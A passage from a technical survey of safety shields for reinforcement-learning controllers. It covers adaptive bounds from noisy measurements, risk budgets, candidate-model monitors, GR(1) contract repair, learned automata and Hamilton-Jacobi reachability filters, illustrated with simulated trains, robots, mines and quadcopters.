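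The unknown can also be a function. On a track with hills, the slope adds an unknown amount f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x. Feng and colleagues assume that engineers know an upper limit F on f(x) and a limit k on how much it can change per metre. Suppose the brakes can slow the train by 4 metres per second squared on level track, F is 3 and k is 0.0025. Without measurements, the guaranteed braking rate is 4 − 3 = 1, and a train at 30 metres per second may need up to 450 metres to stop. If a measurement shows that the slope adds at most 0.5 at the train's current position, this amount can rise by at most 0.0025 × 450 = 1.125 over the next 450 metres, to 1.625. The guaranteed rate is therefore 4 − 1.625 = 2.375, and the train can stop within 190 metres.

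### Updating the bounds from measurements

Measurements contain errors, so a bound based on them can be wrong. Feng and colleagues provide a small programming language in which engineers specify how the system may turn measurements into bounds. For each kind of update, the language generates a proof obligation, a formula that the engineers have to prove before deployment. For the hilly track, it is

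f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ

The effect of the slope here is at most the value ωᵢ measured at position xᵢ, plus the most it could have changed since, plus the measurement error ηᵢ. The obligation contains no probabilities, so engineers can prove it the same way as the rest of the model. The program then handles the unknown error statistically. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, averaging n measurements equally requires a margin of σz/√n. Here z depends on the risk of a wrong bound that the system accepts for this update. It is 3.1 for a risk of one in a thousand and 5.2 for one in ten million.

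Averaging reduces the effect of noise, but it brings in measurements from farther back along the track. The table shows how much the train has to add to the measured value at a risk of one in ten million. The train travels at 30 metres per second and measures once a second, and the values of k and σ come from two of Feng and colleagues' tests:

| Track and sensor | Latest measurement only | Average of the last 20 |
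|---|---|---|
| Irregular track, precise sensor (k = 0.002, σ = 0.001) | 0.005 | 0.57 |
| Smooth track, noisy sensor (k = 0.00001, σ = 1) | 5.2 | 1.17 |

The latest measurement alone is far better on the irregular track but useless on the smooth one, because the engineers already know that the slope there adds at most 2.5. A separate inference policy, which can itself be a neural network, therefore decides when to update, which measurements to average and how much risk to accept. Bad decisions loosen the bounds but do not invalidate the guarantee.

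That holds only under two restrictions. First, the inference policy must choose measurements without access to their values. If each of 1,000 measurements has a one in a thousand chance of giving a false bound, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and a policy that always picked the most favourable value would probably pick a false one. Second, the system must not reuse a measurement in a later control period. A favourable reading may let the train accelerate, so the train's next position reveals something about that reading, and a policy could use the position to select measurements indirectly by their values. The agent may observe the resulting bounds, because the measurements behind them will not be used again.

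### A budget for wrong bounds

Before a run, engineers set a safety budget, the total probability of failure they accept. Each statistical update uses part of it. If an update would use more than what remains, the system skips it and keeps the old bound. Feng and colleagues prove that if the environment fits the model and the run starts in a safe state, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget. The proof adds up each update's chance of being wrong, so ten updates with a one-in-ten-million chance each use one in a million of the budget. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so it still holds after a policy update.

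A limit on the risk of each action gives no such guarantee for a run, as the robot at the junction showed. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield that adds up the risk the agent has taken beyond the safest choices. Once the total exceeds the limit, the shield permits only the safest actions. Even this does not guarantee that the run stays within the limit, for the same reason as in the coin-toss example. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the risk budget to the chance that the bounds are wrong, instead of to the actions. If the bounds are correct, every permitted action is certain to be safe, however long the run lasts. Other methods set budgets for accumulated cost, which is a different quantity.

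This approach requires a rule that removes all risk once the bounds are known. Such a rule exists for a train, which can brake early enough, but not for a robot that might slip on any route.

If the system starts each episode with a new budget, the budgets add up. With a budget of one in a million per episode, the chance of any failure in 1,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand. For a railway with 1,000 trips a day, this upper limit reaches 0.365 in a year. The actual chance may be lower, but a budget that looks tiny for one trip may be too large for a whole network.

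### Four simulated tests

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four tasks and repeated each experiment three times:

- A train repeatedly travels over the same hill and has to stop within the last 100 metres before a station.
- A train has to do the same on a new track in each episode and learns how to spend its budget. The researchers tested it on irregular tracks with a precise sensor and on smooth tracks with a noisy one.
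- A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know. It can locate the bridge only with its lamp on and from within 5 metres.
- An aircraft has to avoid another aircraft that may or may not follow the rules of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system.

They compared the adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield, which uses only the bounds known at the start. All three agents received the same estimates as inputs, so differences in reward do not come from one agent having better information than another.

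| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, smooth tracks | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| River crossing | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

With these settings, no agent crashed under either shield, during or after training. Without a shield, trained agents still crashed in every case except the irregular tracks, and the aircraft crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 steps. The adaptive shield also recovered much of the reward that the fixed one lost. In the river task, the robot with the fixed shield could never determine where the bridge was, so it never crossed. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until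 it found the bridge.

The absence of crashes is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because the simulators follow the models exactly and the budgets were too small for a failure to be likely. A better test is to raise the budget until failures appear. On the smooth tracks, the results were as follows:

| Budget per episode | Crashes in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 124 | 10.2 |
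| 0.001 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 0.0000001 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 0.000000001 | 0 | 8.6 |

Training lasted at least 4,000 episodes, so a budget of 0.1 would permit 400 or more crashes on average. The observed number is well below that, but higher than the 94 crashes without a shield. A shield with a large budget can therefore lead to more crashes than no shield, perhaps because the agent comes to rely on it, as the Snake agents did. Making the budget ten thousand times smaller, from 0.001 to 0.0000001, reduced the train's reward only from 9.4 to 9.1. The same change reduced the aircraft's reward from 8.9 to 6.6.

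The aircraft task also shows how a small budget determines what evidence the system can use. A radio call and an analysis of the other aircraft's path can each indicate that it follows the rules, and each does so falsely one time in 10,000. The budget is one in ten million per episode, so the system cannot rely on either signal alone. The two errors are independent, so both occur together only one time in 100 million, which is within the budget. When both signals indicate that the other aircraft follows the rules, the system can therefore choose a gentler manoeuvre.

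The agents learned to use their budgets well. On irregular tracks, a fixed policy that updated at every step earned 9.6, and one that updated every 20 steps earned 8.5. On smooth tracks, the same two policies earned 6.4 and 8.7. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both settings, the best result on smooth tracks and close to the best on irregular ones. It also stopped using its budget in the last few steps before the station, where the train has to brake anyway.

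The adaptive shield's advantage also depends on the statistical method used to set the margin. Sensor readings on the single hill can fall anywhere within 0.3 of the true value, so the margin for normally distributed errors does not apply. Feng and colleagues compared two general inequalities that can be used instead. For an average of 20 measurements at a risk of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.35 metres per second squared, while Chebyshev's gives 39, far above the known limit of 3. With Chebyshev's inequality, the adaptive shield earned 5.4, no better than the fixed one.

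### Computing time and human effort

The controllers act once a second, and the shield's unoptimised code added between 0.4 and 2.4 milliseconds to each simulation step. Updating the bounds took most of that time. Checking the action took less than a quarter of a millisecond, because the check only evaluates a formula.

For comparison, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specification* (2025) describes a shield that adapts when safety requirements change during operation. The shield takes a few minutes to prepare, and each adaptation takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long. Such a shield would suit a robot that occasionally receives new instructions, but not a controller that needs a new bound several times a second.

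Feng and colleagues' method runs fast because people do more of the work beforehand. An engineer has to find the invariant, write the model and prove the obligations. KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 obligations in the tests automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. The hill train's invariant was the hardest, although its model has only a few variables. A realistic train has many brakes, a changing load and delays in its controls, and the tests do not show how much harder its proof would be.

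### When the unknowns keep changing

The theorem covers any fixed values of θ and φ that satisfy the stated assumptions, so the same proof can apply to trains with good or poor brakes. It does not cover a train whose brakes get worse during the run. Suppose measurements have established a braking rate of at least 0.8, and rain then reduces the true rate to 0.5. The rule still lets the train accelerate with 296 metres of clear track, although the train now needs 461.5 metres. Even if it brakes as hard as possible from the next period onwards, it passes the end point at about 13 metres per second.

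More measurements would not correct this, because the system replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter. That is reasonable for a constant, since a true bound stays true, but when the quantity drifts, the system keeps an outdated bound. Once the budget runs out, the statistical updates stop. The train then remains safe indefinitely if the unknowns are constant, but otherwise it keeps relying on a false bound.

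A known limit on the rate of change helps here, as it did with the robot's skid estimates. Feng and colleagues model the other aircraft's height and vertical speed as varying over time, but assume that its vertical acceleration never exceeds 3 metres per second squared. Ten seconds after a measurement, the vertical speed may have changed by up to 30 metres per second, so old measurements soon become much less useful. In the simulations, however, each aircraft kept the same acceleration throughout an episode, a much milder kind of change than the model permits.

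The same idea could keep the train safe as its brakes wear. If the braking rate can fall by at most 0.01 an hour, a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.7 after ten hours, and the distance needed to accelerate grows from 296 to 335.5 metres. The train therefore has to keep measuring, and every update uses part of the budget. A fixed budget can still last indefinitely if later updates use less of it. For example, the first update could use 60 per cent of the budget, the second a quarter of that amount, the third a ninth of that amount, and so on, and the total would never exceed the budget. With a budget of one in a million and normally distributed errors, the margin at the hundredth update would be only about a third wider than at the first, for the same number of measurements.

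To handle changes between trips, the system can discard its bounds and start each trip with a new budget, as it does in the tests with varying tracks. This protects a train whose brakes were replaced overnight, but not one that enters a rainstorm halfway through a trip. The assumptions about the sensor must also stay true. If the sensor develops a constant error, averaging more measurements narrows the bounds around a wrong value.

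Feng and colleagues' shield has no model monitor to detect when the train brakes more weakly than the bound allows. Fulton and Platzer later extended justified speculative control to choose among several candidate models after such a mismatch. For the train in the rain, an alarm during its final stop would come too late because the train would already be braking as hard as it can. A short brake test on an open stretch of track would reveal the problem while the train still has room to stop.

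## Replacing a model whose assumptions fail

A brake test can correct a wrong braking rate in a train's safety model, but it can't correct a model that treats a moving vehicle as parked. That assumption is built into the model's equations or rules, so those have to change. Engineers can prepare several models before deployment, let the system repair its rules after one fails, or let it learn a model from its own runs.

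### Several models with proofs

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare alternative models with verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its safety proof together so that every new model comes with a proof. The proofs use differential dynamic logic, as the train's proof does. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, adjusts the control rule to allow for it and adapts the proof. Another replaces a fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and the controller must keep clear of the whole circle. A third, which needs no initial model, searches for linear equations that fit data from earlier runs, then derives a safe controller and a proof.

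A system could apply these updates during operation, but Fulton and Platzer consider them easiest to apply before deployment, because computing new models and proofs takes a lot of processing. During operation, the system only has to evaluate the two ModelPlex monitors that belong to each model. At every control step, it does the following:

1. It compares the machine's last movement with each model's prediction and removes the models that do not fit.
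2. It finds the actions that every remaining model permits.
3. The agent chooses one of these actions and learns from the result.

Suppose a robot has to get past a cleaning machine in a hall. In one model the machine is parked. In the other it drives around a circle at 0.5 metres per second. The robot can choose among three routes:

| Route | Safe if parked | Safe if circling | Allowed at first | Allowed once the robot rules out circling |
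|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the spot where the machine stands | No | No | No | No |
| Across the circle, away from the machine | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Around the outside of the circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After two seconds, a circling machine would have moved about a metre, which the robot can detect if its sensors are accurate to 10 centimetres. If the machine hasn't moved, the robot removes the circling model and may take the shorter route across the circle. If the machine has moved, the robot removes the parked model but gains no new route, because the circling model was already the stricter of the two.

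The safety theorem requires one model in the starting set to be accurate. That model's predictions always fit, so the system never removes it and never takes an action it forbids. The machine is therefore safe from the first step, before the system has identified the accurate model.

Some models make the same predictions until the agent takes a particular action. For example, a model of a car with strong brakes and one with weak brakes may make the same predictions until the car brakes. An active version of the method therefore sometimes requires an action that is safe in all remaining models and would rule out at least one of them. If every wrong model can be ruled out this way from every state, the method eventually removes them all with probability 1. Otherwise, some wrong models may remain, which restricts the agent but does not endanger it.

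### Tests with a following car and a pedestrian

In the first simulated test, a car had to follow another without hitting it, while an unknown factor multiplied the effect of the following car's acceleration commands. The factor stayed constant within an episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the new method had no crashes, while justified speculative control, Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, had 204. The new method also earned much more reward.

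The new method had an advantage because its candidate models included the unknown factor. The result shows how much a correct candidate helps, but not how likely engineers are to think of one.

In the second test, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it and then approached a pedestrian, who might stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The system restored all its models when it moved from one task to the next. This is safe only if every possible end state of the first task is a safe starting state for the second. Fulton and Platzer report no safety violations in either test. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the exact programs they ran.

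Restoring discarded models also matters when the environment changes. If the parked cleaning machine starts to circle while the robot is crossing its path, the robot has already discarded the model that would have kept it out of that path. Restoring the model would let the robot recognize the danger, but it might not be able to escape.

### When no candidate is right

The theorem does not apply unless at least one candidate model is accurate. A wrong model may survive because no observation has contradicted it yet. For example, if a car's brakes fade when hot, a model that assumes constant braking power may fit every short stop but will fail on the first long descent.

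Observations may also eliminate every model. The published algorithm would then allow any action, because no model is left to rule one out. Engineers would need to add a rule that gives control in that case to a fallback controller verified without those models.

Adding candidate models makes it more likely that one is accurate, but leaves fewer actions that all of them permit. The theorem also requires at least one such action in every state. If one model predicts that the car behind will fail to brake and another predicts that the car in front will stop, slowing down and driving on may both be forbidden.

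### GR(1) contracts

GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of temporal logic, a language for rules about what happens over time. A GR(1) specification requires the system to meet certain guarantees as long as the environment satisfies certain assumptions. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include starting conditions, rules for each step, and goals to reach repeatedly. The specification contains no probabilities, so none have to be re-estimated when an assumption fails.

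Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from such contracts and repair them during operation. One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding:

- **Guarantee 1:** If the water is high, the pump runs in the next step.
- **Guarantee 2:** If methane is present, the pump is off in the next step, because it could ignite the gas.
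- **Assumption 1:** After the pump has run for two steps in a row, the water is no longer high.
- **Assumption 2:** High water and methane never occur together. In symbols, this is G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane), where G means "always".

A program called a synthesiser treats the contract as a game. The environment sets the water and methane levels within its assumptions, and the system responds by switching the pump on or off. The synthesiser computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can still keep all its guarantees. The shield then allows any action that obeys the step rules and stays in this region. The shield keeps the long-term goals achievable but does not force the agent to pursue them.

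The time this takes grows polynomially with the size of the game for GR(1), but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula for unrestricted temporal logic.

If high water and methane do occur together, one guarantee requires the pump to run and the other requires it to be off. The contract does not cover this case, so the shield's behaviour is undefined.

### Repairing a broken contract

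The repair takes five steps:

1. A monitor compares each new observation with the assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the agent's normal operation.
2. A learning program looks for weaker assumptions that allow what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples. For the mine, the simplest change is to delete assumption 2.
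3. The synthesiser checks whether the system can still keep all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, it builds the new shield.
4. If not, it produces a counter-strategy, an example of how the environment can force the system to break a guarantee. The learning program weakens the guarantees until this example no longer breaks them. This may take several rounds.
5. The synthesiser builds a shield from the repaired contract.

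In the mine, guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs in the next step". Allowing the pump to run in methane would also remove the conflict, but the researchers ruled that out because it is dangerous.

Monitors can detect only some broken assumptions. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses large language models to repair robot controllers, defines a violation in terms of the current inputs and outputs and the next inputs, so a monitor can detect it from two consecutive steps. No finite wait can disprove an assumption such as "the methane always clears eventually", because the methane might still clear later. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the monitor warn engineers after a long wait instead of starting a repair.

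### Results in the mine and under water

The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never occurred together, then tested them in one where both could occur at once. Rewards were negative because the simulation penalized pumping, switching the pump and high water.

| Controller | Reward in the changed mine | Episodes that met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
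| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the repaired shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed rule from the repaired contract | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield in this table let the agent decide whenever the two guarantees conflicted. Repairing it lowered the reward only slightly. The fixed rule did much worse because it ran the pump only when the water was high, while an agent could pump early when electricity was cheap.

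The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The contract assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two per step once the supply had fallen to 48 of 64 units. Agents with the repaired shield spent all their time in the winning region, compared with 71 per cent for agents with the original shield. Agents without a shield spent 83 per cent of their time there, probably because enemies hit them before oxygen became a problem.

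Two unshielded algorithms that learn to limit a safety cost also spent 100% of their time in the winning region, rounded to the nearest per cent. Both failed in the changed mine, so the evidence for the repaired shield is stronger in that environment.

Georgescu and colleagues do not report how long the repairs took, but warn that the exchange between the learning program and the synthesiser can become a bottleneck. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) report a thorough search on a version of the mine. Their program examined 809 contracts that no system could fulfil and 3,762 that a system could fulfil before it found a single preferred repair. They recommend the method for cases without hard time limits.

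A thorough search can preserve rules that a quick repair would drop. For example, one controller gives two devices access to a shared data connection, on the assumption that nobody ever locks it. After one lock, an earlier repair method, on which the shield's is based, deleted both this assumption and the guarantee that no device gets access during a lock. The new search instead replaces the assumption with one that every lock eventually ends, so the controller keeps all its guarantees.

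In all five case studies, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel found repairs that kept every original guarantee. But observing a single lock is no evidence that locks always end, so these guarantees may depend on an assumption that is the next to fail.

### Learning an automaton from runs

A contract needs someone to write its first version. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a safety model. Their shield learns an automaton, a model with a finite number of states in which each input leads to a definite next state and output. The inputs are the agent's actions and the environment's observable responses. Designers specify only which outcomes to avoid. The method works as follows:

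1. The program arranges all past runs in a tree, in which every sequence of inputs leads to its own state.
2. It merges states when the recorded runs do not show them behaving differently. This lets it predict what will happen after sequences it has never seen.
3. It builds a shield from the resulting automaton and repeats the process regularly as the agent trains.

Suppose a robot drives forward twice, turns left and hits a wall. It has never turned left after only one move forward. If the program merges the states reached after one move and after two, the shield blocks a left turn in both places. This prevents a second collision if the wall runs along the whole corridor, but it blocks a useful route if there is a door after the first move.

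Wrong merges are most likely early in training, when there are few runs to show that two states differ. Waga and colleagues therefore allow a merge only if both states share a long enough sequence of inputs and outputs. This reduces wrong merges but also makes the shield slower to generalise.

The shield also treats untried actions as safe, because blocking them would prevent the agent from learning. The agent may therefore have to experience a danger before the shield can detect it. Waga and colleagues prove safety only "in the limit", once the agent has tried all the available actions and its runs have been long enough to cover all states. The shield gives no signal when these conditions are met.

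Dynamic shielding was tested on seven simulated tasks, with 30 controllers trained per task with each method. It led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour in every task. In a car-racing task, it reduced them by about 77 per cent compared with training without a shield. In a small grid where a robot had to avoid walls and another robot, the number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, which would still be far too many collisions for a real robot.

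The trained controllers earned the highest average reward in five of the seven tasks. In a taxi task, all test episodes were safe, compared with 57 per cent after training without a shield. In the grid, the share of safe episodes fell from 80 to 73 per cent, probably because the shield had blocked useful exploration. Rebuilding the automaton and shield lengthened training by up to about two and a half hours.

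The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so the researchers removed hidden randomness from their tasks. A change in the environment would violate this assumption. If a turn that was safe on a dry floor causes a skid on a wet one, no automaton can fit both runs unless its inputs include whether the floor is wet. The system could discard its old runs, but it would then have almost no evidence against any action and would allow nearly all of them. A shield with cautious probability estimates would block them instead.

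### The interval before the repair

| Method | What engineers must foresee | Time under a wrong model | Guarantee before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate models | An accurate model, with its proof | None, if the starting set contains an accurate model | Yes, on the same condition |
| GR(1) repair | The relevant variables, the first contract and the kinds of repair allowed | From the environment change until the new shield is ready | None once an assumption has failed |
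| Dynamic shielding | The observations to record and the outcomes to avoid | From the start until the automaton is accurate | None |

Fulton and Platzer's method can protect the agent before it identifies the accurate model, because its actions must already be safe under that model, but engineers must include the model in advance. GR(1) repair can respond to a combination of events that nobody expected, but it starts only after they have occurred together. The agent can be paused while the synthesiser works, but a real mine would keep filling with water during that time.

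The Seaquest test also introduced the change at a favourable moment. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so when its oxygen reaches 48 units it can be at most 64 units deep. Surfacing then takes 16 steps and uses 32 units of oxygen at the faster rate. If the change came later, the original shield might already have let the submarine go too deep to surface. For example, at a depth of 92 with 24 units of oxygen left, the submarine would need 23 units to surface at the old rate but 46 at the new one.

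Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired contract always allows the system to continue from its current state. For this submarine, the repair could ensure this only by weakening the rule against running out of oxygen.

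## Recomputing the unsafe region during operation: reachability on a GPU

A submarine that has gone too deep to surface on its remaining oxygen is in a state from which no controller can save it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all such states for a machine that moves according to known equations while an unknown force of limited strength acts on it. It works backwards from the failures and covers every state at once, so a controller can look up whatever state it gets into, whereas the F1/10 car's anytime check works forwards from the car's present state. If the wind, the brakes or the obstacles change, the calculation has to be repeated, and for all but the simplest machines this used to take minutes or hours.

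### A game against the disturbance

The method treats safety as a game between two players. The controller chooses an input u, such as steering or braking, to keep the machine out of a set of failure states. The disturbance chooses a force d within a fixed bound, such as a gust of wind, to push the machine into that set. The method treats the disturbance as an opponent, even though real wind isn't one, because a controller that can withstand the worst disturbance within the bound can withstand all the others.

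The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon, whatever the controller does. From any state outside the tube, the controller can keep the system safe throughout the horizon.

To compute the tube, engineers define l(x), the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, which is negative if x is a failure. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the machine reaches, starting from x at time t, before the horizon ends at time T, if both players play optimally. States with a value of zero or less form the tube.

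For the cart that drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the value is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A slope or a tailwind that pushes the cart towards the wall weakens its braking. These are the values when the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall:

| Strongest push (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Value (m) | In the tube? |
|---|---|---|---|
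| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.17 | No |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | −0.50 | Yes |

For most machines there is no such simple formula, so a program has to solve this equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

- f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes under input u and disturbance d.
- ∇V lists how strongly V depends on each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves.
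- max_u min_d means that the controller picks the input that is best for V when the disturbance responds with the force that is worst for it.
- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time if the state stays the same.
- The term l(x) − V stops V from exceeding the present distance, because the smallest distance from now on cannot be larger than the distance now.

The program divides the range of each state variable into grid points, sets V equal to l at time T, and works backwards in small time steps. If the values stop changing, the tube is also valid for any longer horizon.

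### Using the value as a safety filter

The filter looks up V for the current state. While V is positive, the filter allows any action from the policy. When V reaches zero, the filter overrides the policy with the input that maximises V against the worst disturbance. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the tube stays valid after a policy update.

This rule assumes that the controller can react at any instant, but a real controller acts in steps, and the machine may enter the tube between them. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) enlarges the tube to include every state from which the machine could enter it within one control period if the policy and the disturbance both acted as badly as possible. For the cart without a push, this adds 0.2 metres to the tube.

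Borquez tested both tubes on a simulated car that drives among obstacles at a fixed speed, with control periods between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Of 100 runs, 5 to 11 were free of collisions with the original tube and 67 to 86 with the enlarged one. The remaining collisions probably occur because the car holds each avoiding manoeuvre for a whole period, while the equation is for a car that can adjust it continuously.

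### Why engineers computed the tube in advance

The number of grid points multiplies with every state variable. With 31 points per variable, the grid grows as follows:

| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 961 |
| 3 | 29,791 |
| 4 | 0.92 million |
| 6 | 890 million |

A model of a car moving on a plane needs at least three variables, two for position and one for heading. A model of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can have ten. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six variables.

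Engineers therefore usually computed the tube once, before deployment, and stored it as a table, which meant choosing a single disturbance bound for the whole mission. A bound that covers the strongest possible storm may leave a drone almost nowhere to fly, while one chosen for a calm day gives no guarantee in a storm.

### Learning the disturbance bound in flight

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let a quadcopter revise its bound while it flew and learned its policy by reinforcement learning. The quadcopter's safety model had only two variables, height and vertical speed.

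The disturbance is the difference between the vertical acceleration the model predicts and the one the quadcopter measures. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements, estimates the disturbance at every state from these differences. It also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which is large where few measurements are nearby. If the estimate at some height is 0.3 metres per second squared with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95 per cent range is about 0.1 to 0.5, which becomes the disturbance bound for that height.

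In the first test, the policy started with all its weights at zero, so the quadcopter went into free fall. The filter applied full thrust before the quadcopter reached the floor. After about a minute, the quadcopter could roughly follow its target height, and it never crashed. The bound was fixed at 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction during this test.

In the second test, the quadcopter collected data for 10 seconds, then spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe region. The new region was too large because the Gaussian process had too little data. A separate check detected the error by comparing new measurements with the bound. This check hands control to the safe controller if the bound no longer looks reliable at the current state. The quadcopter stayed away from the floor until it had computed a better region from its first 20 seconds of data.

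In a third test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor, creating a disturbance that the quadcopter's model did not include. The quadcopter hit the ground repeatedly without this check, but when the check was on, it detected the mismatch and avoided the area.

The 95 per cent confidence applies to each state separately. On a grid of 1,000 states, the true disturbance would be outside the bound at about 50 of them on average. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller can still keep the machine inside any region where V is at least some non-negative number α, provided that the bound is correct along the region's edge. But calculating the probability that the bound is correct along the edge takes too much computation for many small computers, so the flights checked only the current state. That check supports only a local guarantee that the safe controller will probably keep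 V from falling at that moment.

### Starting from the old solution

After a small change, most of the old values are nearly right, so a warm start begins from them instead of from l. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that the result is either exact or too cautious, so it never leaves out an unsafe state. In their examples, which included a quadcopter whose mass and disturbances changed, a warm start was 1.6 times as fast as a standard calculation.

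Updating only the affected states saves much more time. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a building without a map and treats everything it has not yet seen as an obstacle. When its camera shows that an area is free, the program recalculates the values there, then those of neighbouring states, and continues outwards until the values stop changing. In simulations with three state variables, an update took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 21 to 52 seconds for a full calculation. The faster method wrongly excluded at most about half a per cent of states.

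The robot can safely use its old tube while it waits for the new one, because each new observation can only add free space. This holds only if the sensors are perfect within their range and nothing in the building moves. If a door closes or the wind rises, the tube grows, and the old one leaves out states that have become unsafe.

Bajcsy and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot with a neural network that planned its route from camera images. The network alone drove the robot into a chair, but with the filter the robot steered away and reached its goal. The researchers had mapped the room beforehand and revealed to the robot only the parts in its camera's view, so the test did not include the errors and delays of mapping during operation.

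Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, combined a learned disturbance bound with warm starts, solving the problem on a coarse grid before refining the result on a fine one. They also split a ten-variable quadcopter model into three parts, two with four variables and one with two, because the parts hardly affect each other when the quadcopter is close to hovering. With splitting alone, an update took about three hours on a laptop. With all the methods, it took an average of 206.6 seconds while the simulator was also running. Until the update was ready, the simulated quadcopter stayed in a smaller part of its old safe region.

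With the two-variable model and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, an update after a change in the wind took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. This shortened the total delay only slightly, because the quadcopter spent most of that time collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process.

### Preparing for a range of conditions

Another way to avoid the wait is to compute tubes for many conditions before deployment. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) describes a neural network trained to approximate V. Its inputs include quantities that may change, such as the strength of the wind or how sharply a vehicle can turn. During operation, the system enters the current conditions and gets the new value almost at once. Training took 75 minutes for a pursuit problem with three state variables and one such quantity. The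 largest example had nine state variables and three such quantities.

In one simulation, a vehicle that was avoiding a pursuer suddenly lost half its turning ability. It began to evade immediately and narrowly escaped when it used the updated value, but when it used the old one it kept heading for its goal and hit the pursuer. The vehicle was already inside the new tube when the failure occurred, and it survived because evading delayed the collision until its turning ability returned. Borquez and colleagues give no formal guarantee, since a network may be wrong about some states.

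This approach also assumes that the current conditions will last. A drone descending between tall buildings may measure a light wind near the roofs, get a small tube for that wind, and then fly down into a wind it cannot handle. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by treating a wind that varies from place to place as one that grows over time along the drone's path.

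The drone measures the wind and how fast it is rising. If the wind is now 0.3, is rising by 0.15 per second and can never exceed 0.75, it could reach its maximum in 3 seconds. The filter uses a value function for a wind that grows this way, and requires that the drone can still reach a refuge before the wind peaks. The refuge is a region, such as the open air above the roofs, where the drone can stay safe even in the strongest wind.

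The engineers must know the maximum wind and how much it can change per metre. If the filter always assumed the fastest possible growth, these limits would support a guarantee, but the drone could do very little. The tested version uses the growth measured most recently, so a sudden increase can still catch it out. These are the results of 50 simulated flights per method with a conventional flight controller:

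| Filter | Flights with a safety violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, current wind assumed to last | 96% | 1.09 |
| Grid, strongest wind everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| Grid, growing wind | 2% | 0.78 |
| Neural network, current wind assumed to last | 90% | 1.19 |
| Neural network, growing wind | 34% | 1.02 |

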